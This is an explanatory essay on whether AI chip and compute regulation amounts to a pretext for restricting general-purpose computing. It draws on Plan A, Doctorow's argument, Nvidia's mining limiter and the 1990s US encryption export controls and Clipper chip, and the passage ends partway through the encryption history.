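# Whether AI policy proposals are a pretext for restricting general-purpose computing

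## What does it mean to call AI policy a pretext for restricting computing?

Governments regulate advanced artificial intelligence (AI) partly through its hardware. They decide which countries may buy the fastest chips, and they require companies to report computation above a set amount. Many people who own, build or program computers worry that these rules will end up limiting ordinary machines too. A few think the rules are intended to do this.

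Both worries surfaced in July 2026 over Plan A, a proposal from a small group of forecasters called the AI Futures Project. The group's *AI 2040*, which sets out the plan, recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) until 2040. To enforce the deal, both governments would track the world's AI chips. Critics called this a "global panopticon" and an "Orwellian dystopia". The blogger Scott Alexander, who had worked on the plan and presented it to readers in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), thought these descriptions were absurd. Alexander (2026) replied in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that the United States already regulates drugs such as Xanax in much the same way, with factories and pharmacies registering and submitting to inspections while most other people never notice.

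In much of this dispute, the two sides were arguing about different questions. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ramez Naam, one of the more careful critics, who called the plan well intentioned and granted its "anti-authoritarian intent" but still found its proposals "profoundly authoritarian". Naam was not accusing anyone of a hidden motive, so defending the planners' motives does not answer his objection. Evaluating objections like his takes some knowledge of how the computers work.

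### What the rules act on

A general-purpose computer is a machine that can run any program its memory and speed allow. A laptop, phone or server reads its instructions from memory, so new instructions can turn it from an accounting tool into a film editor, whereas a pocket calculator's circuits fix what it does. The processor carries out simple steps such as adding, multiplying and copying, and these look much alike in a game and an AI model. The worry is therefore that any limit on AI programs has to act on machines that also run everything else.

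A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, with a program that multiplies and adds them. To train the model, the developer feeds in text or images, measures how far the model's output is from the correct one, adjusts the parameters to reduce the error, and repeats this over trillions of words. Running the model, which engineers call "inference", means using the finished numbers to answer a request.

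Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data, and running takes about two FLOP per parameter for every token the model produces. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text, training takes roughly 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Producing one token takes about 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP, some 45 trillion times less. A developer trains once per model generation, over weeks or months, while token production is repeated billions of times, as *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes.

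A person at home cannot train a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, but may well be able to run a strong model that somebody else trained. A 70-billion-parameter model, compressed to four bits per parameter, takes up about 35 gigabytes, which fits across two good gaming cards. The user also needs a copy of the parameters. Developers of open-weight models publish theirs, so anyone with enough hardware can run or change the models. Such models trail the best closed ones by less than a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). They let people work without sending their data to an AI company, but they also let people strip out the safeguards. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) treats the benefit and the danger as inseparable. Rules about open weights therefore affect home computing more directly than most AI policy does, because they affect which models people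 can run on their own machines.

An AI chip is a processor designed for AI work in data centers. Nvidia's H100, the usual standard for comparison, costs about $40,000 by Alexander's figure. It is related to gaming cards, and modern AI took off around 2010–2012, when researchers began training models on graphics processors. Both still do the same sort of arithmetic, many small multiplications at once, and a top gaming card is perhaps a fifth as fast as an H100. They differ more in memory (80 gigabytes on an H100, 24 to 32 on the best gaming cards) and in the fast links that let thousands of H100s work together on one training run. Gaming cards lack those links, and an ordinary laptop is weaker in every respect. Alexander notes that the largest successful training run spread over separate locations had reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and even that run used AI chips.

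*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives four reasons to regulate hardware even if the danger lies in software. Large-scale AI work is easy to detect because it needs thousands of chips in buildings that draw a lot of power. A seller can withhold a chip, whereas anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it endlessly. Inspectors can count chips and measure their speed. And very few companies can make the chips, so a government needs the cooperation of a handful of firms instead of millions of programmers.

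Rules of this sort usually apply only above a numerical threshold. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to notify the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It set another threshold for hardware, covering clusters in a single data center capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. At a realistic sustained rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, one H100 would need nearly 8,000 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, and a hundred thousand of them would need about a month.

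No home user comes anywhere near that. But Sastry and colleagues expect regulators to have to revise thresholds as chips and algorithms improve. Cheaper computing brings more harmless projects over a fixed threshold, which is a reason to raise it, while better algorithms produce the same dangerous ability with fewer FLOP, which is a reason to lower it. Much of the argument about home computers is about whether regulators would end up raising or lowering the threshold.

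### Four claims

"AI regulation is an attack on general-purpose computing" can mean at least four things, and people slide between them, sometimes within a paragraph.

A pretext is a stated reason that hides the real one. For example, a legislator might propose a register of powerful chips and cite the danger of rogue AI, but privately want a list of who owns powerful computers. Calling a proposal a pretext is a claim about intent, so it needs evidence of intent. Memos or private remarks that contradict the public case would be strong evidence, and so would a sponsor's refusal of a narrower rule that serves the stated purpose equally well. It counts against the claim if a sponsor rewrites the bill on learning that it affects hobbyists, or has made the same argument for years with nothing to gain from it. A rule's benefit to its backers is weak evidence of a pretext, because most rules benefit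 somebody.

The hidden motive must also be to restrict general-purpose computing. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports the suspicion that safety laws are a convenient way to control the AI market. *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* (Noble and McSherry, 2026), from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, objects to the Pentagon's treatment of the AI company Anthropic. Both criticisms could be correct even if nobody involved cared what people run on their home computers.

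**Scope creep** occurs when a rule adopted in good faith is later extended to purposes it was not made for. For example, a law could require data centers to keep customer records so that inspectors can find secret training runs, and ten years later police might search those records for copyright infringement. Critics can show scope creep by comparing what a rule covered when it passed with what officials later used it for. A new rule has no such record, so critics have to argue from older rules and from the drafting, such as whether an agency can change the threshold without a vote. Years of stable use despite political pressure would count against their claim.

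Expanding a policy does not by itself prove that it has crept beyond its original purpose. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes a US rule of November 2026 that extends chip controls to sales to third-party data centers in countries under arms embargo. The rule widens the controls, but it seems to close a gap in the same policy.

Plan A shows how creep could begin with sincere people. The plan includes privacy protections for users of AI, which *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* (2026), a critique on the forum LessWrong, calls "a completely detachable part of the plan". Governments could adopt the monitoring without these protections. One of the plan's authors accepted the point in reply, but asked whether it wasn't also true of every rival plan. Alexander similarly concedes that a less idealistic government might pass only the parts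 that concentrate power.

**Collateral restriction** is a burden that a rule places on activities it was not aimed at. For example, a university that buys AI chips to model the weather might have to register and admit inspectors because a law about AI training covers the chips. Researchers can test this claim without waiting years or knowing anyone's motives, by counting the license applications and delays that fall on people outside the target group and the products that sellers withdraw as a precaution. The claim fails if an exemption for these people exists and works in practice.

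Alexander's comparison with drug control fits this claim less well than it first appears to. The rules barely raise the price of Xanax, which costs about $14 for a month's supply. But Alexander, who is a psychiatrist, also calls them extremely burdensome for doctors and patients, who fill out more forms, miss prescriptions and sometimes face crippling shortages. This harm to patients who have done nothing wrong is modest next to a panopticon, but it is real, and looking only at prices would miss it. To guard against similar harm in computing, Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale AI compute and all non-AI compute from the rules.

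In a **necessary extension**, a rule's own aim comes to require a wider limit, whether or not anyone wanted it. A cap on AI training that covers only data-center chips stops working once enough gaming cards can do the same job, so a government serious about the cap has to deal with gaming cards too. The evidence is mostly technical and can arrive before any rule passes. It includes how many home machines would match one frontier training run and whether anyone could link them unnoticed. Alexander gives Plan A's estimate of the number needed as 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world, which is reassuring for now. But if consumer production were heading for about twice its current level, the planners think governments might have to cap it or have manufacturers redesign consumer chips so that they cannot train AI. At present growth rates, that point would come in the mid-2030s. The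 claim that the limit must widen would be refuted by a lasting gap between home and data-center hardware, or by proof that training across scattered machines can never work well at scale.

Scope creep and necessary extension may feel the same to the owner of a gaming card, since the card ends up under a rule either way, but they need different remedies. Careful drafting and an expiry date can restrain officials who want to use an old rule for a new purpose. These safeguards do little when the original purpose can't be achieved without the wider limit. Policymakers then have to accept the wider limit or give up the purpose, and it is better to make that choice before the rule passes.

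Limits that sponsors announce openly fall outside all four. Plan A would end the training of new open-weight models after 2030, and Alexander calls that "a genuine cost to freedom". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, likewise acknowledges creating "some pathways for authoritarian risk". Critics can argue that these are terrible trades, but not that anyone concealed them.

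### Why it matters which claim is true

A rule's motive can be a poor guide to the harm it does, because a sincere rule can reach far more people than a cynical one. Suppose a large AI company backs a reporting rule with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations purely to burden its competitors with paperwork. That rule would affect a handful of firms and no home computers. Now suppose that people who sincerely fear human extinction get the draft treaty just mentioned adopted. It covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Sixteen of those chips cost about $640,000 at Alexander's price, which a university department or a mid-sized business could afford.

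A defender who proves that a policy was proposed in good faith has answered the claim that it is a pretext, but not objections to its effects. The planners behind Plan A seem to accept this. In the discussion under *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A* (2026), one of them grants that the plan would involve governments in AI more than they are today, and that this is "a genuine downside" for anyone who expects governments to handle it badly. Critics make a related mistake when they conclude that someone wanted a rule to restrict computing just because it would.

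The second inference, that a restriction far out of proportion to the danger must have another motive, is evidence of a pretext only if the sponsor does not believe in the danger. A critic has to establish that disbelief separately, because people disagree enormously about the danger. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, whom Mowshowitz quotes at length, thinks this disagreement divides Plan A's supporters from its detractors. He suggests that someone who expects AI to remain a normal technology will see the plan as a threat to freedom for no good reason, while someone who expects superintelligence by 2030 will see it as naive, but less naive than every alternative. The second person would sincerely propose the same rule that the first finds suspicious.

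## Can a general-purpose computer be stopped from running one kind of program?

In 2011, before today's AI existed, the writer and digital-rights campaigner Cory Doctorow made the best-known argument that general-purpose computers can't be restricted this way. In *The Coming War on General Computation*, a talk at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference, he claimed that nobody knows how to build a computer that runs every program except the ones we dislike. If that is true, a rule against dangerous AI programs will tend to become a rule about who controls the computer.

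### Doctorow's argument

Doctorow begins with a rule of thumb that lets legislators, who are rarely engineers, regulate technology. Nobody would respond to bank robberies by regulating wheels, even though every getaway car has them, because nobody can make a wheel that works for everyone except robbers. A ban on hands-free phones in cars is a more sensible request because a car still works as a car without the phone, though people may disagree about whether the ban is wise.

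Doctorow thinks asking for a computer that doesn't run spreadsheets is like asking for a wheel that robbers can't use, though to a legislator it sounds as modest as asking for a car without one of its features. A computer has no "spreadsheet part" that an engineer could take out. Given enough memory and time, a processor with even a few of the right basic instructions can carry out any computation that any other computer can, a property called Turing completeness.

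Manufacturers who want a limited computer build a general-purpose one and add software that checks what is running, blocks programs they haven't approved and stops the owner from turning off the checks. Doctorow calls the result "a fully functional computer with spyware on it out of the box".

Doctorow argued that the record and film companies were only the first to ask for locked-down computers. Regulators used to be able to approve a radio once, because the factory fixed its behavior. But a software-defined radio can change from a baby monitor into an air traffic transmitter by loading a new program. The US telecoms regulator asked for comments on whether to require locked-down computers in such radios. Doctorow expected similar requests over 3D printers, self-driving cars and gene sequencers, from industries with far more influence than Hollywood.

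Doctorow takes some of these fears seriously and admits that some programs will "even freak me out", but objects that a ban would fail to stop the programs and would leave the surveillance in place. His argument doesn't depend on a hidden motive. He says that misunderstanding computers "does not make you evil". The pressure to go further comes from failure, because when a limit doesn't work, its backers can always say that it didn't go far enough. This is the claim of necessary extension, though people often quote Doctorow in support of the claim of pretext.

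### Copy protection and the Sony rootkit

Doctorow drew this pattern from copyright. A company that wants to rent out a film for one day can encrypt the file and supply a player that unlocks it only on those terms. But the player needs the key and runs on the customer's own machine, so the company has to stop customers from finding the key, saving the unlocked film, and telling others how they did it. Engineers could not prevent all of this, so companies turned to the law.

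In the United States, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 prohibits both bypassing a digital lock on a copyrighted work and supplying the tools to do so, as the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 of Title 17* explains. Every three years, officials can exempt groups of users whom the ban would keep from lawful uses. The Software Freedom Law Center, a legal group for free software, sought an exemption so that people could install whatever software they chose on their own devices. It was seeking that exemption when its lawyer Williamson (2012) wrote up Cory Doctorow's talk in *Cory Doctorow at 28c3*. A law about copying films and music had become an obstacle to changing the software on a phone, a clear case of collateral restriction.

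Doctorow's favorite example is the Sony rootkit. In 2005 the record company Sony BMG sold music CDs that, when played on a computer, installed a program to block copying of the songs. The program was a rootkit, meaning that it hid itself by making the operating system give false reports about which files and programs were present. Doctorow put the number of discs at 6 million. The complaint by the FTC (2007), the US consumer-protection agency, gives about 3 million for XCP, one of the programs involved. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Lockyer Announces Settlement with SONY BMG* gives more than 12.6 million for discs made that year with either of two programs.

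The lock worked because it was hidden. *Rootkits Be Gone* (2007), a Los Angeles Times blog post, pointed out that hackers can easily find and defeat copy protection in plain view, so the FTC's ban on concealment all but guaranteed that people would get around it. This supports Doctorow's argument that locks lead to spyware. But the outcome was more encouraging than his talk suggests. The head of the FTC declared that "consumers' computers belong to them", and the company had to pay for repairs and gave up on copy-protected CDs, at least for a time.

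In its reply, *Not a war on computing*, EFF-Austin, a Texas digital-rights group that Doctorow once helped to direct, doubted that anyone was fighting such a war. Modern industry would stop without a steady supply of fast, programmable processors. EFF-Austin expected storage and heavy processing to move from people's desks to other companies' data centers, known as the cloud, and cited Apple's assistant Siri as an early example. It also defended code signing, which lets a machine run only approved software, for cars and aircraft because a bad program in either can kill people.

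For AI this prediction has largely come true. Most people who use a strong model reach it through an app while the model runs in a data center, and this didn't require banning anything on home computers. But EFF-Austin also warned that centralization "favors the oppressor and the marketer", and whoever runs the data center can decide which programs to allow without restricting anyone's laptop. A reader of Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, worries about the same trend and expects individuals to end up with only "enough crumbs to connect to the cloud".

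### What separates an AI chip from other chips

Most of the computation in training or running an AI model is matrix multiplication. The computer represents a piece of text as a list of numbers, multiplies the list by a large grid of parameters, adds up the products, and passes the new list to the next grid. Games use the same kind of arithmetic to rotate objects and project them onto a screen, and scientists use it to simulate molecules and weather.

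The proportions are different, however. AI needs unusually high memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its own memory, because producing each token means reading nearly every parameter. The compressed 70-billion-parameter model from the previous section fills 35 gigabytes. Good gaming cards read about 1 terabyte per second, so reading the whole model takes 35 milliseconds, which limits output to 29 tokens a second. An H100 reads more than three times as fast.

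The fast links between AI chips matter because chips that share a training run have to combine their adjustments to the parameters after each step. For a model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, the adjustments take up 140 gigabytes. Two H100s in the same server can pass them in about a third of a second, while a home connection that uploads 100 megabits per second would need three hours. Engineers can compress the data or exchange it less often, but the home connection starts out about 30,000 times slower.

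AI models work well with low-precision numbers of 8 bits or fewer, whereas many physical simulations need 64 bits because rounding errors build up. An H100 does roughly thirty times as many 8-bit operations per second as 64-bit ones. Precision therefore distinguishes AI from some scientific computing, but not from gaming, since many games now use a small AI model to sharpen the picture.

A designer who wants a chip that is bad at AI can therefore limit its bandwidth or links and leave the rest alone. Ma and Forzani (2026) tested a similar approach at Princeton in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*. They simulated Nvidia's A100, the chip before the H100, running language models. Cutting its shared cache (a small, fast store of recently used data) to an eighth of its size reduced its speed at reading a prompt by about 80%. Making the cache eight times slower to respond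 reduced its speed at generating text by about 80%. They then applied four such limits to six other programs from science, graphics and file conversion. These slowed down far less than the language model, apart from one physics program that relies on the same memory. Switching off some of the chip's cores, a cruder method, slowed nearly everything.

This is the best evidence that selective slowing is possible, but it covers running models, not training them. Ma and Forzani slowed general routines for multiplying matrices, so a chemistry program that spends most of its time on large matrices would probably slow down too. They propose a throttle that switches on while the chip is working, possibly at a signal from a trusted outside authority, and that no software on the machine can access. An owner who is not that authority would have something very close to the computer Doctorow described.

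A permanently weaker chip avoids that problem because nobody has to monitor it. Doctorow's choice between a free computer and one with spyware leaves out a computer that is slow at the unwanted job. In *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, Ning and Wentzlaff (2025) argue that rules could specify gaming chips "inherently limited in AI performance". Their predictions of a chip's real performance had a spread up to 42 times narrower when they used details of its design as well as its theoretical speed. Wentzlaff also worked on the throttling study, so the case for selective slowing relies heavily on work from one laboratory.

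Experience with deliberately weakened chips is less encouraging. Early US export controls limited both the speed of chips and the links between them, according to ICLE, a law and economics think tank. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links for the Chinese market, but the Chinese company DeepSeek still trained a strong model on H800s. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that owners of chips made for running models could probably repurpose some of them for training without much effort, and that manufacturers would have to make future ones especially inefficient at training to prevent this.

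### Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining

The closest thing to a real trial involved Nvidia's gaming graphics cards. In early 2021, Nvidia wanted to stop people who mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum from buying up its new cards. Mining meant doing repetitive calculations in return for coins. *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021), a post on the company's blog, announced that the driver, the software that operates the card, would check for signs of Ethereum's mining algorithm and cut the mining speed by about half. The post also conceded that the cards are programmable and that users constantly find new applications for them, including gene sequencing and deep learning.

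The limiter was fairly selective. It didn't slow games or the mining of various other currencies, but it did slow the mining of Ethereum Classic, a separate currency with a nearly identical algorithm. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) reported that one card mining that currency ran at 75 million calculations per second on a driver with the limiter and 103 million on a driver without it.

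The limit didn't hold for long. Within weeks of the launch, Nvidia itself released a driver that accidentally removed it on some machines, according to Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again*. The company restored the limit and extended it to more cards, and miners found partial ways around it. In May 2022 a mining-software company announced that it could unlock some cards completely, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022). Ethereum stopped using mining that September, and Nvidia dropped the limiter in October, about 20 months after introducing it. The release notes did not mention the change, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022).

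Cryptocurrency mining should have been easier to restrict than AI. Everyone who mines a given currency has to run the same algorithm, or the network rejects their results, so Nvidia knew what its limiter had to detect. AI developers can rewrite their programs whenever they like. But the limiter depended partly on software, which users can replace. They can't add memory bandwidth to a chip by installing new software. The episode is therefore good evidence against detectors that look for a forbidden program, but much weaker evidence against restrictions that rely on slower hardware.

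Nvidia also sold miners a separate line of cards without display outputs, which could not produce graphics but could still do arithmetic. After Ethereum's change, hundreds of thousands of these mining-only cards faced being scrapped. *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (2025) tests whether one of these cards could run AI instead, partly to relieve shortages that US export controls had caused in China.

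### Are AI chips like uranium?

In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, the blogger thedavidsj rejects a comparison that supporters of strict controls sometimes make between AI chips and uranium, which governments already track without much harm to anyone. In large quantities, uranium has two main uses, bombs and electricity. Inspectors can make sure that it goes only to power stations without knowing what anyone does with the electricity. An AI chip is more like the electricity because it is general-purpose, so controlling it tightly means looking at what its users do.

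Thedavidsj reports having played a leading role in advising the US government on AI chip export controls. Thedavidsj spent "many months" looking for technical ways to block only the excessively risky uses of chips while protecting the privacy and freedom of nearly everyone else, and concluded that there were "probably none to be found". Thedavidsj still accepts some export controls and some know-your-customer rules, but argues that such measures have drawbacks, which grow with their severity.

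One expert's failure to find a workable design doesn't prove that none exists, and the post doesn't list the designs thedavidsj tried. But the conclusion fits what other researchers have written. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists as an unanswered question whether processor activity can be used to reliably distinguish between training a model, running one and doing non-AI work. Even a perfect method would not be enough for thedavidsj's purpose, because the danger lies in what a model is for, and a company training a model to design medicines could run almost the same computations as one training a model to design poisons.

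The opposing view, held by several Astral Codex Ten readers, is that a block need not be perfect as long as it makes misuse expensive. One argues that governments can restrict chips optimized for AI and leave ordinary ones alone, and another estimates that training without AI chips would cost about ten times as much. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a related approach, which limits the size of training clusters but still allows models to be trained and run at a smaller scale. Regulators could apply such a rule based on the scale of the computers, without considering what the program is for.

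The cost argument is strong for training, and Doctorow's copyright examples are a poor guide there. Once one person breaks the lock on a film, everyone can have the film. Someone who works out how to train a frontier model on weak chips still needs a vast number of them, and so does everyone who copies the method. Trained parameters are much more like the film because they can be copied, and running them takes little enough computing that they would remain usable on severely restricted hardware. If the gaming cards in the earlier example became ten times slower, the model would still write about two words a second, which is slow but usable.

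The disadvantage of ordinary chips also shrinks with time. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, they make up a tenfold disadvantage in less than seven years, which is why Plan A considers redesigning consumer chips. Data centers could be closely monitored sooner. *The Closing Window* (2026) says that states that distrust selective monitoring of AI chips may demand to see everything the chips run or, as a last resort, have them switched off.

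## What happened when the United States controlled encryption as a weapon?

Until the end of 1996, American law treated most strong encryption software as a munition, in the same legal category as tanks and missiles. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The scrambling is plain arithmetic, so the government was trying to restrict one kind of program on computers that can run any kind. The restriction formally covered only exports. Critics predicted that it would also limit Americans at home, and officials denied it. Many of the officials' papers are now public, including a few that were once secret, so readers can check who was right.

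### The 40-bit limit

For most of the twentieth century, the main users of strong encryption were armies, diplomats and spies, and US intelligence agencies wanted foreigners to keep using codes the agencies could break. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study requested by Congress, the export rules were meant to delay the spread of strong encryption abroad and to give the government "a tool for monitoring and influencing the commercial development of cryptography". A company that wanted to sell abroad had to show its product to officials first, and in doing so learned what they would allow.

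The State Department and the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes, stretched the rules to claim control even over programs that contained no encryption, if users could add it later. The written regulations didn't mention such programs. This resembles the problem Doctorow describes, since what a general-purpose computer can do depends on what somebody adds to it.

In 1992 the government and a software trade association agreed that mass-market programs could be exported under much lighter rules if they used one of two approved encryption methods with a 40-bit key. A bit is a 0 or a 1, so each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, and 40 bits allow 2⁴⁰ keys, or about 1.1 trillion. The council's committee looked for an analysis behind the choice of 40 bits, couldn't find one, and concluded that it was probably a political compromise.

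A trillion keys sounds like a lot, but an attacker can simply have computers try them all. Between 1995 and 1998, several people did this in public:

| Key length | Possible keys | Date | Equipment | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | Summer 1995 | About 120 workstations and a few parallel computers | 8 days |
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | January 1996 | One graphics computer costing $83,000 | 8 days |
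| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | June 1997 | Thousands of volunteers' computers | About 3 months |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | July 1998 | One purpose-built machine costing under $250,000 | 56 hours |

A French researcher made the first attack and a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made the second. The student's machine tried 830,000 keys a second, enough to test every 40-bit key in 15 days. At that speed, testing every 56-bit key, the length used by the US government's own standard cipher, DES, would take about 2,750 years. But the work can be split among many machines without losing efficiency, because each one can search its own share of the keys. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built the 1998 machine to show that 56 bits were no longer enough.

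### Did an export rule become a domestic one?

Federal law did not restrict encryption within the United States, where any American could buy, sell or write encryption of any strength. The House Commerce Committee's *Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act* (1997) states that the federal government "has never limited the use of encryption products domestically".

Many Americans got the export version anyway. According to the National Research Council, Netscape sold boxed copies of Navigator, a leading web browser of the time, with 128-bit encryption, but limited the downloadable version to export strength because foreigners could download it too. Downloading was so much easier that the weak version became far more common inside the United States. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module that American users could replace, though the council expected many would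 not.

The cause was mostly commercial. American technology companies made about half their sales abroad. Writing a second version with longer keys was fairly cheap, but marketing, supporting and maintaining two versions cost much more, so most companies had a strong reason to build one product they could easily export. *Communications Privacy* (1993), from Congress's auditors at the GAO, had already found that strict export controls limited American firms' ability to compete.

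The rules also affected programs that nobody meant to control. Kerberos checks the identity of people logging in to a network, which the rules were supposed to allow. But it could also encrypt messages, so most sites that distributed it removed all of the encryption code, including the part that checked identities. This is a fairly clear case of collateral restriction, but the overall extent of such restriction is harder to establish. Few people used encryption anywhere in 1996, and the council could not tell how much of that was due to the export rules rather than indifference.

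The case of Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, is the hardest to reconcile with the claim that the rules restricted only exports. In 1991 he wrote PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program for encrypting e-mail, and gave it to friends, who put it on the internet. Copies soon turned up abroad. In 1993 US customs investigators opened a criminal inquiry into whether this amounted to exporting a munition without a license. Prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without bringing charges.

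The rule was meant to stop strong encryption from spreading abroad, and PGP was the kind of software it targeted. But the only sure way for Zimmermann to keep PGP from foreigners was to keep it off the internet for Americans too. Officials never resolved this problem. In 1994 they ruled that a textbook with complete encryption programs printed in it could be exported freely, but that the same programs on a diskette needed a license. Programmers challenged such rulings in court, arguing that code is speech.

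### The Clipper chip

The Clipper chip was the government's attempt to give people strong encryption while keeping its own ability to listen in. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) announced it that April as part of a "voluntary program" with industry. The NSA developed the technology, and NIST, the federal standards agency, issued it as a voluntary standard.

The Clipper chip used key escrow, in which someone other than the user keeps a copy of the key. Two telephones with Clipper chips agreed on a new 80-bit key for each call. At the start of the call, each chip sent a short block of data containing that key, encrypted with a permanent key unique to the chip. Two government agencies each held half of every chip's permanent key. Police with a wiretap order would read the chip's serial number from the block, collect the two halves and decrypt the call. Blaze explains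 in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that this worked however strong the underlying cipher was.

The receiving chip would decrypt a call only if it received a valid block, which it checked using a 16-bit checksum, a number calculated from the rest of the block. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, pointed out that 16 bits allow only 65,536 values, so a user could generate random blocks until one passed, which took less than an hour. The chip would then accept a block with no usable key in it, and the user would have the government's own strong encryption on calls the police couldn't decrypt. NIST (1994) replied that the basic design objective "was met" and that escrow remained "strictly voluntary".

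The flaw embarrassed the government, but buyers had other reasons to avoid Clipper. The cipher was secret, so outside experts couldn't freely examine it, and foreign customers did not want a telephone whose keys the US government held. Stewart Baker, the NSA's former top lawyer, had defended Clipper in public and still liked the idea. But *Letter To Commerce Committee On Oxley/Manton* (Baker, 1997) explains why the market would not supply it. A company wants spare keys for its stored files in case an employee loses one or leaves, but only the police need a spare key for a telephone call that has already ended.

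Officials tried to create demand for escrowed encryption devices. The White House told the Attorney General to buy them with money from seized assets. A White House briefing circulated by Godwin (1994) announced that companies could export escrowed products, which gave those companies an advantage over rivals that could export only 40-bit encryption. Few private customers bought the devices.

### What officials said in private

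Critics had said from the start that a voluntary Clipper made no sense, because criminals would choose something else. The government's own experts agreed in the FBI's *Encryption* (1993), a briefing by FBI, NSA and Justice Department staff that went to the National Security Council in February, two months before the public announcement. It concludes that technical solutions "will only work if they are incorporated into all encryption products", and that legislation to ensure this "is required".

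The privacy group EPIC (1995) obtained the briefing through a freedom-of-information request and compared it with the administration's public promises. In May 1994 a senior Justice Department official had told the Senate that the administration had "absolutely no intention of mandating private use of a particular kind of cryptography". Another report in the same release shows that the FBI wanted to prohibit encryption that did not meet a government standard.

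A claim of pretext needs evidence such as private papers that contradict the public case, and here such papers exist. They contradict the promise that the scheme would stay voluntary, but not the stated motive. The agencies worried about wiretaps in secret, just as they did in public, and nothing in the released text suggests that they wanted control over computers for its own sake, though much of the material remains blacked out. The Justice official may also have been sincere, since a recommendation from three agencies is not a decision by the President. Still, the public had not been told, as White House staff had, that the voluntary plan could not work.

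The position became public in July 1996, when FBI Director Louis Freeh testified to the Senate. He said that if voluntary escrow proved unworkable, "we would look at mandatory controls", according to *Freeh Testimony 7/25/96* (1996), a summary posted online with the testimony.

### The push for a domestic mandate in 1997

The fight in Congress began with the Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act, a bill that would have guaranteed Americans the right to use any encryption and relaxed the export rules. FBI Director Louis Freeh thought it offered the police nothing. Freeh (1997), in *Encryption*, told senators in July that export controls existed mainly for national security and foreign policy, and that law enforcement worried more about strong encryption inside the United States. The evidence of harm was still thin. Encryption without police access frustrated 12 of the FBI's court-approved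 surveillance efforts in 1996, up from 5 the year before, while American police forces together carried out about 1,100 wiretaps a year.

In September, law enforcement officials asked for a key escrow feature in every encryption product sold in the country, "like an airbag in a car" (McCullagh, 1997, *FBI calls for mandatory key escrow; Denning on export ctrls*). Eight days later, a House committee approved such a requirement.

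The House Intelligence Committee's *Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act of 1997* (1997) rewrote the bill. Anyone who sold an encryption product after January 31, 2000 without a way for authorized officials to read the contents immediately would face up to five years in prison. The Attorney General would write the technical requirements. If the government sued to stop a product, the court would have to issue a temporary restraining order automatically, though the company could have the hearings closed to the public. People could keep using products they already had. The use of key recovery agents, the companies that would hold the spare keys, would be "voluntary" under the text, but selling a product without some form of access would be a crime.

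This would have restricted what software Americans could sell each other, although the debate had been about exports. It failed at the next committee. Representatives Oxley and Manton offered a similar amendment in the Commerce Committee, with a deadline of January 1999. Baker wrote to the chairman to oppose it, warning that rushed access features would open security holes in banks that had none. Baker also pointed to an easier mandate, a 1994 law requiring telephone companies to keep their networks open to wiretaps, which was "in a state of near paralysis" three years later.

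On September 24 the House Commerce Committee rejected the amendment by 35 votes to 16 (Bellovin 1997, *Commerce Committee votes down Oxley-Manton*). It then approved a version of SAFE that prohibited mandatory key escrow, by 44 votes to 6. But the chairman of the Rules Committee, who could keep bills off the House floor, had said that SAFE would not get there without key recovery (McCullagh 1997, *Congress to compromise away crypto-rights, from ComDaily*). Neither version became law. Two years later, the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Report 106-117* still stated that policy did not restrict the domestic use, sale or import of encryption.

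### How the controls came down

While Congress argued, the administration was using export licenses to promote escrow. American Banker's *Banks May Benefit from Call for Stronger Encryption* reported Vice President Al Gore's statement in July 1996 that looser export rules depended on the industry accepting key escrow. At the end of that year, the government moved most commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's milder controls. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years, but only if they committed to building or marketing a key recovery system.

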